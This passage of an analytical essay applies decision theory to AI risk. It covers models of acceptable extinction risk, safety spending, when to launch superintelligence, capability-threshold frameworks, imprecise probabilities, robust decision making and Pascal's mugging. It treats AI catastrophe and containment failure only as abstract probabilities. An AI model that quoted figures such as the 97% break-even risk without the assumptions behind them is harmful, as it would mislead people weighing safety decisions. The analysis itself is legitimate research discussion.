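| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, the answer therefore depends on the shape of the utility function. If it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years in this model, a large risk is worth taking under all three functions, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

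Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, can push the answer in either direction. Jones counts future people as well as present ones. When he reduced the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more value. When the benefits also included halving the death rate, the same reduction raised the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

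In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a stricter conclusion. In their models, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction would remain. This result also depends on a limit to how much utility wealth can bring, because without one, enormous wealth can outweigh the risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

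Jones's first paper doesn't consider making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what they should pay for safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

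In his main case, the risk is 1%. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. A draft from March 2025 concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if we give no weight to future generations.

That figure seems too high for those inputs. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth about $50,000 a person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. The draft appears to measure spending in ten-year periods while valuing a life in single years of consumption. Spending the first year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000.

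Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, could still be right. Ten years of this spending would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.085 percentage points. The first safety measures may well be that effective, but this is the most important assumption, and nobody has good data on it. The case would also be stronger if the risk were higher. At 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, spending the first year's GDP on safety would bring a benefit worth $250,000 a person.

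### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately increases expected lifespan when

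(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% also depends on giving a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. It would be about 76% for someone with ten years left and 31% for someone with 70, so the old and the young have different interests.

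Counting future generations changes the answer even more. Suppose 800 billion more people will be born if humanity survives, and each will live for 80 years with or without AI. If we count their years equally with those of people alive today and don't discount the future, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 15%. With ten times as many future people, it falls below 2%.

The simple calculation also doesn't account for how the years are shared out. A plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would score higher, since the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Bostrom acknowledges that this model leaves out important considerations, and he later adds several.

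One addition is the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, while only about 2.5% of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%, and another year would no longer improve the odds enough to make up for the deaths.

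The table gives the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for that rate of safety progress.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
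| Also, each extra year is worth less than the one before | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting and quality of life change the waiting times by a few years. The choice to count only existing people matters more, because it makes ordinary deaths the main harm from waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) instead weighs the risk from AI against the risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from other causes were 0.1% a year, humanity should keep waiting for much smaller safety gains than a person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying should. Binder therefore warns that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

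Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until they have it and then pausing, often for months or a few years. His models also include tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one version, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected utility in both, because a test can show that further waiting isn't worthwhile.

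A real pause might differ from the modeled one. Bostrom worries that development could move to secret or military projects, that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that progress in chips and algorithms could make AI advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He thinks a leading company could avoid many of these problems by using its lead time to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

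### Rules that act at a threshold

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use simpler rules. They define levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards when a system reaches a level or when the company can't rule out that it has. In August, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra reached the "critical" level. It also reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

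A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability can make the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility. Suppose a system that has a dangerous hacking ability would have a 10% chance of being used to do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent this and cost 5 units. They are worthwhile if the company's credence that the system has the ability is above 5/(0.1 × 1,000), or 5%, so the two approaches agree if the company treats the ability as ruled out when its credence is below 5%. If it instead uses a threshold of 1%, it will sometimes add safeguards that cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. If the possible harm is 10,000 units, the break-even credence is 0.5%, and a company with a 1% threshold will sometimes leave out safeguards that are worth their cost.

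The two approaches can also lead to different decisions because a capability threshold doesn't measure risk. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and leave out factors such as how attackers behave and what they target. If criminals can already use an equally capable model from another company, a new release may add little danger. A system just below the threshold with a hundred times as many users could be more dangerous than one just above it. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare risk estimates with limits set in advance.

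Pareschi (2026), in *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction*, defends a separate threshold for action when a mistake would be irreversible. An archivist may think a digital copy is very likely readable, but she should still check it before destroying the only original. Pareschi concedes that expected utility gives the same advice if the loss is large enough. If there is a 1% chance that the copy is unreadable and the loss would be 1,000 units, the expected loss from skipping the check is 10 units, compared with 1 unit for doing it, so she should check. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be 0.01 units and she should skip the check, but a strict rule would still require it.

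Even so, she may have good reason to adopt the strict rule if she doesn't trust her own estimates. The same is true of a company under pressure to release. Suppose its staff would estimate an 8% risk in calm conditions but persuade themselves it is 4% as a deadline approaches. They would then release a system with an expected loss of 8 units to avoid losing 5 units from a delay. A rule they had adopted earlier could prevent this, which might justify the occasional unnecessary delay.

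### Whether the calculation gives cover to its inputs

People can also choose the inputs to get the answer they want. A manager who favours release could put the chance of a flaw at 2.5%, the harm at 80 units and the loss from delay at 6, which makes the expected loss from release a third of the loss from delay. A colleague who favours delay could choose 4%, 125 and 4, which makes release the worse choice. Each number is close to the original, and an outsider might accept any of them.

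A commenter raised a similar objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expecting people to quote it in support of going faster although its calculation sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the interests of existing people the whole of morality, but that it is worth working out what they imply so that a more complex view can include them. This is a fair defence of the research, but it won't stop someone from quoting the 97% without its assumptions. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

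The usual reply is that a written calculation lets other people find what is wrong with it. A reader who distrusts Bostrom's conclusion can see that his calculation counts only people now alive, and can add future generations. Anyone can multiply $10 million by half of 1% and compare the result with the spending in Jones's draft. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses in AI development. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best choices, and that the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases where the original did not. A vague argument that pausing does more harm than good would have been harder to correct.

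This reply works only if people can see the inputs and know enough to question them. Jones and Bostrom published theirs, but a company's 3% may be based on tests no outsider has seen. The company could make its figures harder to manipulate by publishing the break-even probability before the audit and letting independent auditors estimate the chance of a flaw. If a flag then led the auditors to raise their estimate to 20%, the company couldn't justify release by doubling its estimate of the loss from delay, since that would raise the break-even probability only to 10%.

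## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

The release calculation began with a 3% chance of a flaw. A company that had built few similar systems might see no reason to prefer 3% to 2% or 10%, and might say only that the chance was between 1% and 20%. Some philosophers and economists think it should reason with the whole range. Critics reply that a range can leave people without a way to choose between options, or allow them to turn down a guaranteed gain.

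### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. A champagne maker that knows what share of its bottles burst can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost, but an entrepreneur with a new kind of product has no such figure. John Maynard Keynes thought that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Elga (2010) quotes this as a tempting view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and then argues against it.

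A follower of Savage can answer that people reveal their credences by the bets they prefer. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets for which this doesn't work. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
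| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2, and Bet 4 to Bet 3, because they know that Bet 1 wins a third of the time and Bet 4 two-thirds. If they had exact credences and maximised expected utility, the first preference would require P(red) > P(blue). The second would require P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which means P(blue) > P(red). No single set of probabilities can satisfy both inequalities. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair.

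The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this pattern as common in experiments, though some studies find it less often. It also mentions that the pattern could be explained with exact probabilities if people suspect that anyone who offers them a bet on blue has put very few blue balls in the urn. Another reason to doubt that the preferences are wise is that someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between betting on blue and betting on yellow will win a third of the time, whatever the urn contains. A person who is free to choose her colour therefore shouldn't pay extra to bet on red. A company that doesn't know the chance of a flaw has no similar way to remove its ignorance.

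### Sets of probabilities

A person with an imprecise credence has a set of probabilities instead of one. Philosophers often imagine the set as a committee whose members each have exact credences that obey the probability rules. The person considers one claim more likely than another only if every member does. When she gets new evidence, each member conditionalizes on it, and the results form her new set.

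The set contains more information than the range for each claim. In Ellsberg's urn, the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the two add up to 2/3 in every member of the set. The two ranges alone omit this constraint.

Elga illustrates the appeal of using a range of probabilities with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to defend, and a faster computer wouldn't help. James Joyce thinks that such evidence makes an exact credence unreasonable. Other philosophers think that a range is allowed but not required.

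Ranges can also come from exact figures. Suppose a company thinks its monitoring and its containment each have a 10% chance of failing, but it doesn't know how the failures are connected. The chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 1% if the failures are independent, but the company would need a reason to assume that.

The most obvious objection to using a range is that it needs two exact numbers instead of one. A company that can't defend a probability of 3% may find it no easier to defend a range of 1% to 20%. Supporters can reply that the limits are approximate and that small changes to them rarely matter, but sometimes those changes do matter.

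A company that tries to avoid the problem by using every probability from 0 to 100% will never learn anything from an audit. The audit can't change the probabilities of 0 and 100%, and the rest still cover everything in between after updating. If the company instead starts with a range from 0.1% to 99.9%, five independent flags would raise the lower limit to about 97%.

Ranges are also harder to test than exact forecasts. For example, it would be hard to show that a forecaster who always said "between 1% and 20%" was inaccurate. The Brier score compares a single probability with the outcome, and Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, reports that philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure the accuracy of a range.

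### The release decision with a range

Releasing the system has an expected loss of 1 unit if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and 20 units if it is 20%. Delaying it means a loss of 5 units. The range includes the break-even probability of 5%, so the committee members disagree about what to do, and the company needs a rule for such cases.

Under maximality, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected utility according to every probability function in the set. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* compares maximality with several stricter rules. One is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Minimax regret, another common rule, considers how far each act falls short of the best act according to each probability function, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

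| | Chance of a flaw | Maximality | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 1% to 20% | Either | Delay | Delay |
| After a flag | 7.5% to 67% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| After a clean result | 0.2% to 5.3% | Either | Delay | Release |

Before the audit, release could be as much as 15 units worse than delay, while delay could be at most 4 units worse than release, so minimax regret favours delay. After a clean result, release could be only about 0.3 units worse and delay about 4.8 units worse, so minimax regret favours release. The worst-case rule still favours delay, because release has an expected loss of 5.3 units under the most pessimistic probability in the range. That result depends on a small difference in the original range's upper limit, since the worst-case rule would favour release if the limit had been 19%.

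The range leads to a clearer decision if the audit is free and quick. Auditing first, then repairing only after a flag, has an expected loss of 0.5 + 23.5p, where p is the chance of a flaw. This is lower than the 100p from immediate release for every p between 1% and 20%, so the company shouldn't release immediately under any of the three rules. The choice between auditing and repairing straight away still depends on p, with auditing having the lower expected loss when p is below about 19%.

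With more than two options, maximality can permit an act that no member would choose. Suppose one safeguard prevents 10 units of harm if the flaw is in the system's security, a second prevents 10 if the flaw is in its behaviour, and a third prevents 4 in either case. Whatever the probabilities, at least one of the first two safeguards prevents 5 or more units on average, so no member would choose the third. But if the company's range for a security flaw is wide enough, one member prefers the third safeguard to the first and another prefers it to the second, so maximality permits it. A rule called E-admissibility forbids it, because that rule permits only acts that at least one member considers best.

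### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no such rule is satisfactory and that a perfectly rational person would have exact credences. He imagines someone whose credence in a claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. She knows that she will be offered Bet A and then immediately Bet B. She cares only about money and will learn nothing about H between the two offers.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
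| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both bets leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever happens. Someone with an exact credence would never refuse both, because she accepts A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But if someone with a range of credences considers each bet by itself, maximality allows her to refuse A because part of her range is above 60%, and then to refuse B because part of it is below 40%.

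She could avoid this by always betting as if her credence were the midpoint, 45%. Her price for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be exactly $45, and Elga sees little point in refusing an exact credence while accepting exact betting prices.

Another proposal is that refusing Bet A should narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she will accept Bet B. Elga objects that her choice is not evidence about H. If H were "it will rain", then under this proposal a person who happened to put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain.

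She might instead keep her range but plan to accept B if she refuses A, or hold that each refusal is rational on its own but refusing both is irrational. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who also cares only about money. Bet B offers Sally the same possible gains and losses whether or not anyone offered her Bet A earlier, so he concludes that the earlier offer can't make it irrational to refuse B now.

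Elga first thought that the worst-case rule failed too, but corrected this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The person can reason backwards from her later choice about B. If she refuses A, she will refuse B, because its worst-case expected value is −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because a certain $5 is better than a worst case of −$5. She therefore accepts A, since $5 is better than nothing. Chandler proves that, whatever her range of probabilities, someone who follows this rule will accept at least one of the bets, provided she expects to remain rational and to remember what she did. He also shows that maximality and E-admissibility still allow her to refuse both.

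In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets and point out that the worst-case rule leads to odd choices in other cases. In *Imprecise probabilities and unstable betting behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) sides with Elga against several of the replies, arguing that people with imprecise credences will bet unpredictably.

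Suppose a government's credence that AI will advance quickly runs from 10% to 80%. One department considers a policy with the payoffs of Bet A, and another considers one with the payoffs of Bet B. If each department rejects its policy separately, the government gives up a certain gain. If the government considers the policies together, every member of its committee ranks adopting both above adopting neither, so rejecting both is impermissible even under maximality. Elga's argument is a good reason to judge policies together. It is less convincing as a reason for exact credences, because it assumes that earlier refusals mustn't influence later choices. Gustafsson's money pump for completeness relies on a similar assumption.

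### Evidence that widens the range

The audit can widen a range, even though one would expect evidence to narrow it. The flag widened the company's range from 19 percentage points to about 59. That is easy to accept, because a flag is bad news and every member became more worried. In a stranger effect, called dilation, a person's range will widen no matter what she learns.

Roger White's example uses a fair coin. Suppose an engineer knows whether a system is flawed, and an outsider's credence that the system is flawed ranges from 10% to 80%. The engineer covers both sides of the coin, then writes the true description ("flawed" or "sound") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin in front of the outsider, whose credence in heads is exactly 50%.

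If the coin lands with "flawed" on top, it has landed heads only if the system really is flawed. A member with credence p in a flaw now has credence

0.5p / [0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)] = p

in heads, so the outsider's credence in heads widens to between 10% and 80%. If "sound" is on top, it widens to between 20% and 90%. Either way she loses her exact 50%, although she knows before looking that this will happen.

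White considers this a defect because she seems to learn nothing from the label about how a fair coin landed. He also thinks, based on the Reflection principle, that if she can foresee having a wider range, she should have it already.

Joyce defends the widening by arguing that the label is evidence about the coin, even though the outsider doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails. If the label were "you have won the lottery" instead of "flawed", seeing it on top would be strong evidence of tails, because it is almost certainly the false description. Each member of the set also satisfies conservation of expected evidence, since the average of p and 1 − p is 50%.

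In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler show that dilation occurs only when the probability functions in the set differ on how two things are connected. The evidence counts against the claim at one end of the range and for it at the other. Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are really arguing about which set of probabilities fits the story, and that imprecise credences can be consistent on either view.

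The widening looks more reasonable in another case with the same mathematics. A company is 50% confident that its system is sound and consults an AI reviewer that either always tells the truth or always lies. If the company's probability that the reviewer is truthful ranges from 10% to 80%, a verdict of "sound" widens its confidence in the system from 50% to that same range. The company has no good way to decide whether the verdict should reassure it.

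Dilation can still cost money for someone who uses the worst-case rule. Suppose the outsider can pay $40 for a bet that wins $100 if the coin landed heads. Before seeing the label, she expects to gain $10. Her worst-case expectation is a loss of $30 after seeing "flawed" and a loss of $20 after seeing "sound", so she will refuse the bet either way. If she can't bet before the label appears, she should be willing to pay up to $10 to avoid seeing it. A person with exact credences who maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid information that affects only her own choice. The outsider's willingness to do so is probably a more serious problem for the worst-case rule than Elga's bets.

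### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Wide ranges cause the most trouble when people try to count all the effects of their actions. Helping someone across a road slightly delays the traffic. That delay can change which children other people conceive, and one of those children might become a tyrant. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this is no reason to worry, because not helping is just as likely to lead to a tyrant, so the possibilities cancel out.

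Greaves was more concerned about what she called complex cluelessness, where someone has specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects but no clear way to weigh them. Founding a safety-minded AI company could be an example. The company might develop better safeguards and persuade others to adopt them, but it might also intensify the race to build more powerful systems. There is no reason to think these effects cancel exactly.

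Suppose a founder's committee disagrees about whether her company would lower the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point or raise it by the same amount. With 8 billion people alive, either change amounts to 40 million lives in expectation. Maximality permits her to found the company or not. Both choices would still be permissible if founding it also saved 1,000 lives for certain, because 1,000 is tiny compared with 40 million.

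Andreas Mogensen applied this reasoning to charity in 2021. Most people who compare charities by their effects strongly prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves lives at low cost, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. But preventing deaths also affects population, economic growth and politics for generations. Mogensen argued that someone with imprecise credences about these effects may have no obligation to prefer the malaria charity on the basis of its total consequences. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt maximality, and others will conclude that total consequences are a poor guide to where to give.

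### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni has recently argued that the problem goes deeper, because people are unaware of many possible outcomes and understand others only vaguely. Suppose a policy on AI is better than the alternative by 2 units on average in the outcomes a person has considered. She gives 10% to the catch-all, "something I haven't thought of", and can say only that the average difference there is somewhere between −50 and +50. Her overall estimate is then

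0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−50 to +50),

or anywhere from −3.2 to +6.8. She can't say whether the policy is better. DiGiovanni thinks that most comparisons of large-scale actions are like this for someone who cares impartially about all their consequences, so that such a person has no reason of this kind to prefer one action to another.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses the argument because it relies on imprecise credences. Exact credences would give the person in the example an answer, since the policy is better if she puts the average difference in the catch-all above −18 and worse if below. But if she has no reason to choose −10 over −25, the answer seems to depend more on her choice of number than on her evidence.

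A more practical reply is that people have to choose anyway, because doing nothing also has long-run effects. Someone who feels on reflection that the policy is probably good may as well follow her best guess. If such guesses were right 52% of the time, following them in 100 decisions with equal stakes would lead to 52 correct choices on average, compared with 50 from tossing a coin.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person's guesses are right 52% of the time. Nobody has feedback on guesses about the next thousand years, and a person who was right only 48% of the time would do better by flipping a coin. Having to choose isn't evidence that a guess is any good. A defender of imprecise credences can also agree that one must act, since maximality always permits at least one act when there are finitely many options, but it doesn't provide a reason to choose among the permissible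 acts.

The best-guess reply is therefore strongest for decisions whose main effects are close enough for people to have relevant experience. A company deciding whether to release a system can learn from earlier releases and audits, even if it still ends up with a range of probabilities. It is much less clear that a best guess about an AI policy's total effect on the distant future deserves any weight. A person might then reasonably decide on other grounds, such as the policy's effects on people alive now or a duty not to put others in danger.

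### Looking for acts that do acceptably in many cases

Robert Lempert and others developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation. The method starts with the available plans instead of the probabilities. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

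For the release decision, the company could try different values for the chance of a flaw and the loss from a delay. The table gives the expected losses, assuming the audit is free and the company accepts an expected loss of up to 8 units.

| Chance of a flaw | Cost of delay | Release | Repair | Audit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5.2 |
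| 20% | 15 | 20 | 15 | 7.6 |

Releasing and repairing are each unacceptable in two cases, while auditing first is acceptable in all four. Repairing would have been slightly better in the third case, but the company can choose to audit without knowing which case it is in. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise preferring policies that suit a range of risk estimates.

The result depends on which cases the company includes. Suppose a new kind of flaw makes the audit useless, so that it flags flawed systems no more often than sound ones. With a 20% chance of a flaw and a delay cost of 5, auditing first would have an expected loss of 18.5 units, well above the limit of 8. If the company includes this case, no plan is acceptable in all five cases. If it leaves the case out, it in effect gives it a probability of zero. The result also depends on the limit, since auditing first would fail in the fourth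 case if the limit were 7 units.

The company can't include every conceivable case either, because every plan looks terrible in some imaginable future. It has to decide which cases are plausible enough to count, which is a rough judgement of probability. Defenders can say that this is easier than choosing one exact number, and that the analysis shows where such a number would matter. Suppose the company thinks that the third case describes its situation, except that the audit may be useless. Auditing first then has an expected loss of 5.2 units if the audit works and 18.5 if it doesn't, so repair is better however likely the audit is to work. In the first case, with a 1% chance of a flaw, auditing first has an expected loss of only about 1.4 units even if the audit is useless, which is still better than repair. The company's doubts about the audit therefore matter much less than whether the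 chance of a flaw is near 1% or near 20%.

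## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Someone who maximises expected utility has to count every outcome to which she gives a probability above zero, whereas a company that tests its plans against many cases can leave out the ones it finds too far-fetched. Counting far-fetched outcomes usually makes no difference, because an ordinary loss multiplied by one in a billion is almost nothing. But if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, a large enough one can offset any probability above zero, so a possibility she hardly believes in may decide what she does.

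### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with ten times the money. Pascal thinks the chance of that is perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal says he finds this much harder to believe. So far the mugger has not given him a reason to hand over the wallet, because Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the offer grows.

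The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values every extra happy day equally. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of them, so Pascal's expected gain in days is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99.

Pascal hands over the wallet. All the numbers are finite, so he can't blame the paradoxes of infinity.

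His mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability, whatever its size. If his credence fell a hundredfold each time the promise grew tenfold, bigger promises would have less expected value for him. That is reasonable up to a point, since a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. But his credence would have to keep falling without limit as the promises grew, and it is hard to see what could justify being that sure of anything.

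*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version of the mugging that involves numbers as large as the mugger's but no magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, appealing to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued until the sun burned out in 5 billion years, 650 quadrillion more people would be born. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would then save 650 of them in expectation. By this reasoning, someone who could either do that or rescue 100 people from a fire should leave the 100 to die.

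Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes how much this way of counting puts at stake and points out that mundane harms from AI are far more likely. Their higher probability is a good reason to pay attention to them, but it doesn't rebut the calculation, in which the size of the future makes up for the low probability of extinction.

### Fanaticism

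*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a probability ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making endless blissful lives possible in the far future. A fanatic funds the research, even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

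Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in 1,000,000. That result is a reason to distrust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but it isn't by itself a reason to accept fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give such a reason in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance that the ticket works by only 0.1%, so she keeps accepting. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with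 a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹. It doesn't work, and she dies that night.

She has three ways to respond. She can insist that the last ticket was the best, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. She can say that each ticket was better than the one before but the last was no better than the first, which violates transitivity and exposes her to the kind of money pump that cost the professor $60. Or she can refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. At that point, no number of extra years would compensate her for a 0.1% fall in the probability.

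Timidity has odd results of its own, although it sounds the most sensible. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. Engineers can change it to save 10,000 instead. The changed machine has a 1% failure rate, but still saves 999 people if it fails. A second change makes it save 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and saves nobody if it fails. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good as this final one, even though every change looked like a clear improvement.

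### The Indus Valley

Wilkinson raises a stranger objection to rejecting fanaticism. Suppose a woman prefers saving one life for certain to a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. She cares about how good the world is in total, including lives in the ancient Indus Valley, and she is very unsure how good those lives were.

The certain rescue adds one life to every possible total. If her uncertainty about the past covers a wide enough range, one life hardly changes her chance of reaching any particular total. The gamble's one in a billion chance of an enormous gain can then matter more, so that the gamble is more likely than the rescue to reach any given total. Stochastic dominance requires her to prefer an option with this advantage, so she should gamble. This principle is much weaker than expected utility theory, and few people would want to deny it. But if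 she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how good life there had been, she would go back to preferring the rescue, whatever she had learned. She already knows this, but stochastic dominance still requires her to gamble while she is uncertain.

The argument works only if she can't put a firm limit on how bad the past could have been. With such a limit, the rescue guarantees a total that the gamble doesn't, so stochastic dominance no longer favours the gamble. Wilkinson accepts that people may know enough about ancient history to avoid the problem. He also cites Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for the argument to apply to many gambles with odds of one in a billion.

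### Putting a limit on utility

The simplest way to resist the mugger within expected utility theory is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose the utility of n good lives is n/(n + 10 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life is then worth about 10⁻¹⁰. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving any number of lives is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, so no promise can outweigh saving one life. Lara Buchak's risk weights don't stop the mugger without such a limit. If Pascal squared his probability, the mugger could still succeed by promising more than 10³² days.

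If utility has an upper limit, what someone should do can depend on people she can't affect. Suppose she can either create 4 billion good lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating 10 billion. If nobody else exists, the formula gives the certain option 0.286 and the gamble 0.25, so she should choose the certain option. If a trillion people already live good lives in another galaxy that she can't affect, the gamble becomes the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas consider this dependence on distant places a serious drawback of timid views.

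To resist threats as well as promises, she would also need a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad when there have already been many.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. But any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. If someone is offered an even chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff. Treating all of these probabilities as zero would make the offer worthless.

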